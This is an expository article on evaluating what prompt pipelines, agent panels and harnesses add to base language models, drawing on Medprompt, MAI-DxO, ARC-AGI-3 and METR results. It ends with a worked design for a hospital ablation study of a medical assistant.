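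The team removed the test problems from their own training data, but the 2025 contest problems were public before these models came out, so the original developers may have trained on them. The live IOI 2026 run avoids this risk.

### What moved into the model

Testing has moved furthest into the model. AlphaCode needed an outside program to run its code, while o3 and its successors choose when to run code and what to test. Selection has partly moved too. At the ICPC, a reasoning model chose what to submit, whereas o1-ioi combined a learned scoring function with human-designed grouping and penalty rules. But the systems whose makers describe them in detail still write many programs and choose among them, and NVIDIA still uses a fixed program to manage this process.

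General products now include some of this machinery. When Google announced its ICPC result, subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could already use a lighter version of Deep Think in the Gemini app. A researcher who adds an overlay to such a product may be adding a second pipeline to one that is already there.

AlphaCodium gained 17 points on the test problems partly by giving GPT-4 a way to run its code and fix the errors. A 2026 model with a code interpreter can already do this, so AlphaCodium would probably add much less to it.

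## Prompt pipelines, panels of agents and test harnesses

Medical questions rarely come with automatic tests like the ones AlphaCodium ran, so an overlay without documents or a calculator can only change how it calls the model. It can include worked examples in the prompt, ask the same question several times, have the model criticise its own plan, or control what information carries over from one call to the next.

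### Medprompt

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested how much such methods could improve GPT-4's performance. In the preparation stage of their overlay, Medprompt, GPT-4 answers the questions in MedQA's training set and writes out its reasoning. If an answer is wrong, the program discards the question, since the reasoning is probably faulty too. Otherwise it saves the question, the reasoning and the answer as a worked example.

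In one question, a 22-year-old marathon runner has pain in his right ribs, and ribs 4 and 5 don't move properly when he breathes out. The task is to choose the muscle that would help correct this. GPT-4 reasoned that the main muscle involved wasn't among the options, then picked pectoralis minor because it attaches to ribs 3 to 5 and can pull them down.

For each test question, the program finds the five most similar worked examples and puts them in the prompt. This search resembles RAG, but the examples mainly show GPT-4 how to reason about that kind of question. GPT-4 then writes out its own reasoning and chooses an answer. It does this five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program uses the most common answer.

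Shuffling the options counters a known bias. A model may favour option C whatever it contains, so if the options stayed in a fixed order, five runs could all repeat the same mistake. Shuffling spreads the model's biased votes over several answers.

Voting across repeated runs helps on questions a model usually gets right and hurts on those where it usually makes the same mistake. Suppose a model picks the right option in 70% of its runs on a question and the same wrong option in the rest. The right option wins a five-run vote if at least three runs choose it, which happens 84% of the time. If the model picks the right option in only 40% of its runs, voting lowers its chance of success to 32%.

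On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, compared with 81.4% in an earlier test with five fixed examples. Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time. Written reasoning raised the score by 3.4 points, then worked examples and voting with shuffled answer options raised it by 2.2 each. Using 20 examples and 11 votes raised the score only to 90.6%, or about five more correct answers.

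These contributions are approximate because the techniques overlap. If voting corrects some of the same errors as written reasoning, whichever was added first gets the credit for those corrections. A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages each technique's contribution over every possible order. This requires testing all eight combinations of the three techniques, which the team left for later work.

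The 8.8-point total may also include the effect of a newer base model. The 81.4% comes from GPT-4's first release, while Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 version, according to the follow-up paper.

Despite its name, Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine. Compared with a prompt with no examples, it raised GPT-4's average score by 7.1 points on the medical tests and by 7.3 points on eight other tests in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing. GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples in its prompt used its own explanations (86.9%) than when they used explanations that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with medical training (83.8%). Both prompts used five fixed examples and no voting.

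Tuning a prompt on the same questions used to measure its success can inflate the result, so the Medprompt team kept a fifth of each medical test hidden until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others, which is good evidence that the gain did not come from tuning on the test questions.

### Plain o1-preview does better

A year later, several of the same researchers repeated the exercise with the reasoning model o1-preview. The table gives some of the results in *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024). "Plain" means a simple prompt without examples.

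| Test | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

Plain o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on eight of the nine tests used to compare them. The Japanese exam took place after the cutoff for o1-preview's training data, so contamination is unlikely to explain its lead there. On that exam, even plain GPT-4o matched the older GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

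Nori and colleagues then tried Medprompt's techniques on o1-preview. Putting five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples were neutral or harmful on average across all the tests. They suggest that the examples may have confused the model. A prompt that described the task in more detail helped slightly. Prompting for written reasoning was no longer necessary, because o1-preview had learned to reason during training.

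Voting still raised the score on every test, but it was expensive. Answering all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few examples (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with five votes from o1-preview (96%). A single run of o1-preview also scored 96.0%, so voting can't have added much on this test. MedQA itself may have limited the score, because its key has wrong or ambiguous answers to some questions.

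One simple instruction did work. o1-preview reasoned for longer and tended to score higher when the prompt told it to take as much time as it needed than when the prompt described an emergency and asked for a quick answer. An overlay can therefore improve a reasoning model's score just by making it think for longer, so a fair comparison has to give the base model as much time to think.

### MAI-DxO's panel of doctors

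Exam questions give the model all the facts at once, so an overlay has little to organise. A doctor, however, has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark and an overlay for these decisions.

The benchmark, SDBench, consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with a description of two or three sentences, for example of a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and respiratory failure. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the information they request. If the file contains no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test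 was irrelevant.

Another model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. When physicians regraded a sample, they mostly agreed with the Judge, and where they disagreed, they usually found it too strict.

SDBench also estimates the medical bill. Each physician visit costs $300, and questions asked in a row count as one visit. Ordering a test ends the visit, so asking questions, ordering a test and then asking more questions is billed as two visits plus the test. A program matches each test to a US billing code and looks up its price in a large health system's 2023 price list. The prices are rough but the same for everyone.

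The overlay, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
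- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. An optional budget tracker estimates the price of the proposed tests so that the panel can cancel some. In the most expensive version, several panels work on the same case independently, and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses.

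In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the first round with the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

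### What the panel added to the base models

These are the results for o3 on all 304 cases:

| Setup | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget got about 10 more cases right than o3 alone. That difference was not statistically significant, but the panel's 40% saving was. Several panels together got about 21 more cases right than o3 alone, which was a significant difference, but o3 alone had only one try. Part of that gain might come from making several attempts, which could also be done by running o3 alone five times and taking a vote.

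The panel improved the accuracy of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta by an average of 11 points. The gain was largest for the weaker models, and it was significant for every model except o3 and the smaller o4-mini. These two are reasoning models that already did well on their own, so the result fits the pattern in the Medprompt results.

Nori and colleagues developed the panel mainly with GPT-4.1 and kept the 56 newest cases hidden until they had finalised it. Accuracy and cost also improved on those cases, most of which came out after the models' training data ended. Memorisation and tuning to familiar cases are therefore unlikely to explain the improvements.

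The saving is harder to attribute to the panel's structure. The models working alone were instructed to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money. MAI-DxO's panel included a doctor whose only job was to save money. Some of the difference may come from the instruction to save money, which could fit in one sentence of an ordinary prompt. Testing this would require running o3 alone with the same instruction.

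### MAI-DxO and human physicians

Most of the publicity about MAI-DxO compares it with physicians. In the 2025 preprint, 21 generalist physicians from the US and UK diagnosed 19.9% of the cases they tried, at an average cost of $2,963. They were not allowed to search the web or consult any other reference. The abstract highlights that o3 with MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the physicians. But o3 alone, at 78.6%, was also almost four times as accurate, so readers can learn almost nothing about the panel from the comparison.

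Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases of the same kind. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

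The emergency cases fill a gap in the preprint, which covered only rare or puzzling illnesses. Allowing references raised the human score by 14 points, which shows how much that score depends on the rules. In a real hospital, specialists would handle many of the complex cases, but no team of specialists took part.

None of these human scores measures whether the panel improves on its base model. The closest evidence in the October results comes from a cheaper version of MAI-DxO, which scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. If those systems include base models working alone, the result resembles the one for o3, with a large saving and little change in accuracy. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments with physicians' in a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

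### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The panel changes what a model is asked to do, but a harness can change a score just by changing what information the model retains. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out by trial and error. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

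*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on the previous model, describes the two harnesses. A game takes many moves, and the harness sends the model repeated requests during it. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. If it works out that a certain tile opens a door but doesn't write that down, it may have to discover it again later.

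Unlike the standard harness, the adapted version, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that the harness passes on but can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue without losing its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The run with the adapter also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, so the improvement didn't come from spending more on computation.

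OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, then tripled them by retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

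The model matters at least as much as the harness in GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% a few months earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, a rise of about 62 points, while the adapter added 37. GPT-6.2 Astra lost about 30 points without the adapter, so newer models may depend on it less, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

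Neither of the adapter's features is specific to games. Both should help an agent that works through many requests and needs conclusions from earlier ones, for instance when it debugs a large program. They would do almost nothing for a MedQA question, which takes a single request. The benefit should be somewhere in between for a test with several tool calls, such as Warner and colleagues' calculator test. These predictions are based on how the adapter works, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't test them.

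The choice of standard harness matters when a company wants to show what its own software adds. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% without it. If most of that gain comes from better memory, the model's maker might be able to offer the same improvement through a setting. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores semi-private, so the two scores may also come from different games.

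Extra software doesn't always help, even on this benchmark. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry built on a template for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Its best run had all the extra software turned off. The entrant also found that results on the public games did not predict the official score well.

### Harnesses for software agents

Commercial coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also harnesses, which let a model read files, edit code and run commands. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether these products outperform the simpler harnesses it normally uses by comparing their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

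*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) describes two of METR's harnesses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. Triframe adds a second call to the model for strategic advice before every action. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither product outperformed METR's default harness for the same model. Earlier METR tests gave similar results.

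This matched comparison is useful because the products came from the models' own makers. But time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error, so METR could have missed a modest improvement. The agents also worked alone on tasks with a definite end, whereas programmers may value Claude Code for features that help them supervise and correct the model.

In another test, changing the harness made a large difference. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, tests agents with different combinations of model and harness. In one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Sayash Kapoor, who co-leads the leaderboard, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, a harness made for the benchmark, and 78% with Claude Code. When he corrected grading mistakes by hand, the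 Claude Code result rose to 95%.

METR and the Princeton team tested the same model in the same product and reached different conclusions, probably because their baselines differed. The Princeton researchers had built CORE-Agent in 2024 for much weaker models, and features designed to help a weak model can hinder a strong one. METR's ReAct harness does little more than return the result of each action to the model, which may have been enough for Opus 4.5. A commercial harness can therefore appear to improve results a lot or hardly at all, depending on the harness it is compared with.

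### When organisation still adds much

The largest gains for strong models came from removing limits imposed by the test harness. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard harness made the model rely on its own notes, and on CORE-Bench, an old harness may have limited the model's performance. Anyone testing a specialised assistant on long tasks should first give the base model a good modern harness with its memory features turned on. Otherwise the assistant will get credit for something the model's maker already offers.

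Prompt pipelines and panels of agents now add little to a strong reasoning model when it is answering a single question with all the facts supplied. Voting over several runs still helps if the model's answers vary and the right one is usually the most common. But it costs several times as much as a single run and can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

A panel may be more useful when success depends on something the model doesn't do by default. o3 was already good at finding the diagnosis, but it ordered thousands of dollars' worth of unnecessary tests. Using a panel to avoid those tests could save a hospital a lot of money if the estimated savings carry over to real patients, but the panel is only needed if a simpler instruction wouldn't save as much.

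A hospital running MAI-DxO on GPT-4o would still have had good reason to switch to o3. GPT-4o alone diagnosed 49.3% of the cases, and even twice the panel's average gain would bring it only to about 71%, still below o3 alone. This counts against Nori and colleagues' argument that MAI-DxO spares hospitals from having to adopt each new model because it works with any of them.

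## Designing a comparison that isolates the overlay

The MAI-DxO results are missing a useful run, in which o3 works alone but is given the panel's instruction to save money. Testers can avoid gaps like this by planning the extra runs in advance.

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that answers staff questions about medicines. The assistant runs on a general model that the vendor has named, and it keeps that model's web search and code interpreter. The vendor has added four parts: instructions for medical questions, a search of the hospital's protocols and a licensed drug reference, a dose calculator, and a checking step. The model makes three calls per question, to draft, review and correct its answer. The hospital can switch off each part.

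### Ten versions of one assistant

Researchers call each version of a system in an experiment an arm. Here every arm runs the same release of the base model through the same software, in the same week, and answers the same questions. The scores in this table are invented.

| Arm | What the model gets | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare base | The question and a one-line instruction | 70% |
| Tuned base | The best prompt the testers can find | 75% |
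| Base with general tools | The tuned prompt, web search and code | 80% |
| Base with equal budget | The same, with as many calls as the assistant makes | 82% |
| Full assistant | General tools and all four of the vendor's parts | 86% |
| Assistant without document search | Everything else | 81% |
| Assistant without calculator | Everything else | 84% |
| Assistant without medical instructions | Everything else, with the tuned base prompt | 85% |
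| Assistant without checking step | Everything else | 85% |
| Placebo | The full assistant, with irrelevant passages | 78% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a gain of 16 points, from 70% to 86%. But a better prompt accounts for 5 of those points, general tools for another 5, and extra calls for 2. The hospital could get these 12 points without the vendor. The specialised parts add only the last 4, from 82% to 86%.

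Removing the document search lowers the score by 5 points, removing the calculator lowers it by 2, and removing the instructions or the checking step lowers it by 1 each. These losses add up to 9 points, more than the vendor's parts add together, because the parts depend on one another. If a question needs a dosing rule from a protocol and then a calculation, the assistant misses it when either part is removed, so the same question counts in both losses. Removing one part at a time can also understate what the parts contribute. If web search and the document search can both find a rule, removing one of them changes nothing, and the testers have to remove both to see that the assistant needs at least one.

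Switching off the checking step also removes two of the three calls. To keep the number of calls equal, the arm without checking should use those two for something neutral, such as rewording the draft.

In the placebo arm, the model receives passages retrieved for a different question, in the usual number and format. A pharmacist confirms that they don't contain the answer. This arm tests whether the content of the passages matters, because an instruction to answer from sources might make the model more careful whatever the sources contain, and graders might trust any answer with citations. If the placebo scored 85%, these effects would explain most of the benefit of the document search. The placebo scored 78%, which is 3 points below the arm without document search, so irrelevant passages lower the score. The benefit of the search is the 5-point difference between 81% and 86%, because the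 8-point difference between the placebo and the full assistant also includes the harm from irrelevant passages.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example of a result that looks different once a placebo is included. Several copies of a model each received part of the evidence and debated the answer. They did worse than a placebo with mismatched content, and worse than guessing. They did better than a baseline that used less compute, and on its own that result might suggest that the copies had usefully shared their evidence.

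The hospital should log the result of every question in every arm and the passages the search returned, so that it can distinguish failures of the search from failures to use a good passage.

### Tuning every arm

A vendor may have spent months on its instructions, while the base model often gets the first prompt the tester thought of. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading such a comparison can be. They compared seven medical language models with the general models that developers had further trained on medical text to create them. For each model separately, they tried up to eleven prompt formats and, when the prompt included worked examples, ten sets of examples. They then tested each model with the prompt that had done best on practice questions.

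Without worked examples, the medical models did significantly better than their bases in only 9.4% of the comparisons. Jeong and colleagues then repeated the analysis less carefully, using the prompt that suited the medical model for both models and counting any higher score as a win. The medical models won 70.5% of these comparisons. Because the second analysis changed both the prompts and the statistics, tuning the prompt only for the medical model explains just part of the increase.

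With three worked examples and careful tuning, the medical models were significantly better than their bases in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The study tested extra training on models that are now old, so these percentages don't predict how a 2026 overlay would do. But testers can tune the arms of an overlay experiment in the same way.

The prompt can also change how models rank. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with a standard prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%.

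Across the benchmarks, the best prompts raised accuracy by about 6 points on average. Most of that gain came from telling the model to reason step by step, and automatic methods for refining the prompt added almost nothing more. The reasoning model, o3-mini, gained the least. Tuning the base model's prompt for a fair comparison may therefore take little work, especially if the model already reasons by default.

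The hospital could set aside 100 practice questions and allow each arm 20 attempts at a better prompt. The arms with a part removed need these attempts too. If retrieval is removed but the prompt still includes an instruction to cite the retrieved passages, a lower score may only reflect a confusing prompt. None of the practice questions should appear in the final test.

### Giving the base model an equal budget

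Extra calls can raise a score without adding any medical knowledge. Suppose a question has two options, and each answer from the model has a 70% chance of being right. The majority of three independent answers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Asking three times and taking a vote therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. But answers from one model are rarely independent, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. If the model repeated its first answer on half the questions, the vote would be right 0.5 × 0.784 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 74.2% of the time, and if it did so on every question, voting would not improve accuracy.

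Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed that repetition could match the gains of much more elaborate software. They tested several coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and compared them with a simple retry program. That program ran GPT-4's code on the example tests that come with each problem. If the code failed, it asked GPT-4 again, up to five times in all, with a setting that made the later answers more varied. These are averages over five runs:

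| System, using GPT-4 | Problems solved | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry program | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB, which traces the code step by step to find faults | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion, which has the model write about its mistakes | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which explores many versions of the code | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB's debugging seems to add 3.7 points over a single attempt. Retrying added 3.6 points for less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as retrying but solved fewer problems. HumanEval is easy for GPT-4, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that methods like these might help more on harder programming tasks.

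Without such tests, the hospital can't retry until an answer passes. It can take the most common answer if the answer is a number or one of a few options. For written advice, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline that generates several independent answers and uses a last call to produce a final one from them. With three calls, the base model would write two answers, then use the third call to combine them or choose between them.

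Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, in which five copies of a model debated their answers. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, and debates 71.5%. But a vote among the copies' first answers, without any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. In nine published studies of systems with several agents, 53 of 123 gains over a single answer disappeared when the systems were compared with repeated sampling instead.

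Two systems that make the same number of calls can still use different budgets, because a call with long retrieved passages uses more tokens. *PACE* lists six things to measure: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of independent attempts, and uses of outside tools. Two systems will rarely match on all six, so before seeing any scores, the tester has to choose which ones to match.

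The two budgets don't have to be exactly equal. If the base model does at least as well as the assistant on the same budget or a smaller one, the overlay has provided no advantage. But if the assistant does better on a larger budget, the extra budget could explain the difference. In the hospital's experiment, it is therefore safer to give the base model slightly too much.

Two other studies matched different resources and reached similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched single agents and teams on thinking tokens, and the single agents did at least as well. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) matched them on the number of calls, and the team had no clear advantage. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only did as well as the single agent.

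### Choosing the questions

Contamination of the shared base model can hide a real gain by leaving fewer errors for the overlay to fix. An overlay can also look better than it is if its library contains the test questions and their solutions, or if its developer built it around a public test. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

They also describe a less obvious case, an agent called STeP, which led the web-browsing benchmark WebArena with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed routines for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, STeP opened a user's profile on one site by adding a fixed ending to the web address, a routine that would fail if the site changed its addresses. The hospital should therefore search the assistant's library for its test questions and keep the questions private from the vendor.

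#### A new exam in Brazil

An exam released after the models were trained is one source of unfamiliar questions. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models and Charcot, a medical assistant from the Brazilian company Voa Health, on the exam's 2026 edition. The general models dated from 2025 or earlier, so they are unlikely to have trained on it. Each system took the exam five times without web search or tools, with the questions and answer options reordered each time.

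Charcot averaged 97.0% and GPT-5 94.3%, a gap of fewer than three questions out of 99. The paper's main test found no significant difference between Charcot and the six best general models, though another analysis, which adjusted for question difficulty, distinguished it from all but GPT-5. Voa Health funded the study, and three of the authors own shares in the company.

Running the exam five times showed how much each system's score varied by chance, usually by less than a point. But every run used the same 99 questions, and a different exam might have given a different ranking.

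The runs also exposed an error in the answer key. On one question, all ten systems chose the same option every time, but the official key listed a different one. The exam authority later changed the key to match their answer. Charcot had also given that answer, which suggests that it hadn't memorised the original key.

On eight other questions, at least three systems gave the same wrong answer in all five runs. On one of these, about fluid around the lungs, eight of the ten systems did. Voting over repeated runs would not have corrected these errors.

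#### What clinicians ask

Exam questions can be too easy to reveal a difference. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested ten systems on 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, and the best system answered only seven more correctly than the worst. When the same systems interpreted complete laboratory reports, they earned between 18% and 45% of the available points, which leaves much more room for an overlay to help.

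An exam may also cover the wrong subjects. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA of how about 950,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence. Only 13.9% of their questions were about diagnosis, so a test of diagnostic puzzles would leave out most of what they asked. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management. Clinicians also asked a lot about fields other than their own, where they are less likely to notice a mistake. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in another.

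The JAMA study covered about 271 million questions but did not check the answers. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and users of another product may ask different questions. The hospital's best source of questions is therefore its own staff. The hospital could randomly sample the questions they already send to AI tools, remove the patients' details, and keep the dull questions as well as the interesting ones.

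#### Questions that only the documents can answer

Some questions can be answered only from the assistant's own sources, such as which antibiotic the hospital's protocol recommends first for a bladder infection. These questions are a good test of whether the document search works, but the overall result depends heavily on their share of the test.

Suppose the assistant gains 60 points on questions that need the hospital's documents and 1 point on all others. If a tenth of the questions staff ask need those documents, the average gain in use is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 points. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give an average gain of 30.5 points. The hospital should report the two gains separately, then weight them by how often staff ask each kind of question.

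The test could also include an arm in which a person adds the right protocol to the base model's prompt. If the assistant does about as well as that arm, its search is finding the right protocols. Some questions should be ones that the documents appear to cover but don't answer, to check whether the assistant reports that it found no answer.

### Grading the answers

The hospital should decide how it will grade answers before anyone sees them. Zhao and colleagues fixed their questions, criteria and scoring method on 1 May 2026, before they tested any models. Physicians had divided each expected answer into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source. Anyone who disputes a score can look up that passage, and if a guideline changes, the team can find the criteria that need revision.

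Graders should be specialists in the subject of the question and shouldn't know which arm produced an answer. Hiding the arm is difficult if only some arms cite the hospital's protocols, and removing the citations may not be enough, as Vollmer and colleagues found. The hospital can at least ask its graders to guess the arm and publish how often they guessed correctly.

#### Length and format

Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same questions. Scores rose by about 5.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 extra characters, so an overlay might gain that much just by making answers 1,000 characters longer. Part of the gain could be deserved, since a longer answer may include a warning that a short one leaves out, but anyone can also get a longer answer from the base model by asking for more detail.

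The simplest control is to ask every arm for the same layout and at most, say, 200 words. This may remove something users value, so the hospital could also have a smaller set of answers graded in their original form. The controlled answers are better for measuring the overlay, and the originals are better for deciding whether staff will like it.

#### Checking an AI judge

Ten arms and 500 questions produce 5,000 answers, a lot for specialists to grade. An AI judge could grade most of them if specialists first check its work on a sample. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI judges with ten physicians on 19,000 short answers. The best judge agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (0.694 against 0.709, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

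However, four of the five models that graded their own answers gave them higher grades than judges from other model families did. The physicians were more likely to decline to grade an answer when the question was difficult, while most of the AI judges almost never declined. An AI judge may therefore give a definite grade to the answers that most need a specialist to assess them.

A judge's bias towards one model's style matters less in the hospital's experiment than in a comparison between products, because every arm uses the same base model and should benefit about equally. A bias towards citations is a bigger problem, since it might favour only the assistant.

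The specialists therefore need to check the AI judge on answers from every arm. Zhao and colleagues had three physicians check 1,296 of their AI judge's decisions, and it agreed with the physicians' majority about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But all the answers in that check came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it couldn't reveal a bias for or against another system.

#### Separate scores

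An answer can give the right dose but leave out a dangerous interaction with another drug, so the hospital should score correctness and omissions separately. It should also count a refusal as a failure if the answer is in the documents, but as the right response if no reliable source has an answer.

Citations need their own score because a real reference may not support the claim it follows. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but didn't assess whether they supported the answers. To assess support, a grader has to open the cited passage and compare it with the claim.

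For a fair comparison, the prompt in every arm has to ask for sources. In Zhao and colleagues' laboratory cases, models lost points for not naming the guideline behind a conclusion, although the prompt hadn't asked for it. Those scores partly measure whether a model cites sources without being asked.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording token counts as well as prices, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change. The test also has to resemble normal use. NovelQA, a benchmark about novels, asks all its questions about a book at once, and retrieval there costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. When users ask questions one at a time, the model has to process the whole book for each question, and retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much as that.

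The hospital should record the slowest responses as well as the average time. A pharmacist may put up with an assistant that usually takes ten seconds, but not if one question in twenty takes five minutes.

### When the vendor keeps the assistant closed

Many vendors won't name their base model or let customers switch off the overlay. The hospital can still run the four base arms, using several leading general models instead of one. The results can help the hospital choose a product but, as in the mid-2026 studies of clinical assistants, won't show what the overlay added. If the assistant beats all the general models, the vendor's additions probably helped, provided the assistant's undisclosed base model is one of those tested, which the hospital can't check.

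Voa Health doesn't disclose Charcot's design, its training data or whether it uses retrieval, so Silva and colleagues don't attribute its high score to any particular feature. OpenEvidence came first on Zhao and colleagues' laboratory cases, but the researchers used it through its website and most of the other systems through APIs, so they draw no conclusion about medical systems in general.

The hospital can still vary some parts of the product without access to its internals. If the product accepts uploaded files, staff can test it with the right protocol, with no protocol and with an irrelevant one. This is a matched comparison for the uploaded protocol, even if the rest of the product stays secret.

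With a fixed library, the hospital can compare the assistant's lead over a general model on questions the library covers and on questions it doesn't. If the assistant leads only on the covered questions, the library is the likely reason. If it leads by as much on the uncovered questions, the base model, the instructions or extra training are more likely explanations. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because the two sets of questions may differ in other ways, including difficulty.

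To protect the vendor's secrets, an independent tester could run all the arms under a confidentiality agreement and publish the scores without naming the base model. The hospital has the most power to insist on this before it signs a contract, when it can also require the vendor to give notice of any change to the base model. After signing, the hospital could rerun a fixed set of private questions every month. A sudden change in the scores might mean that the vendor has replaced the base model, in which case the earlier results would no longer apply.

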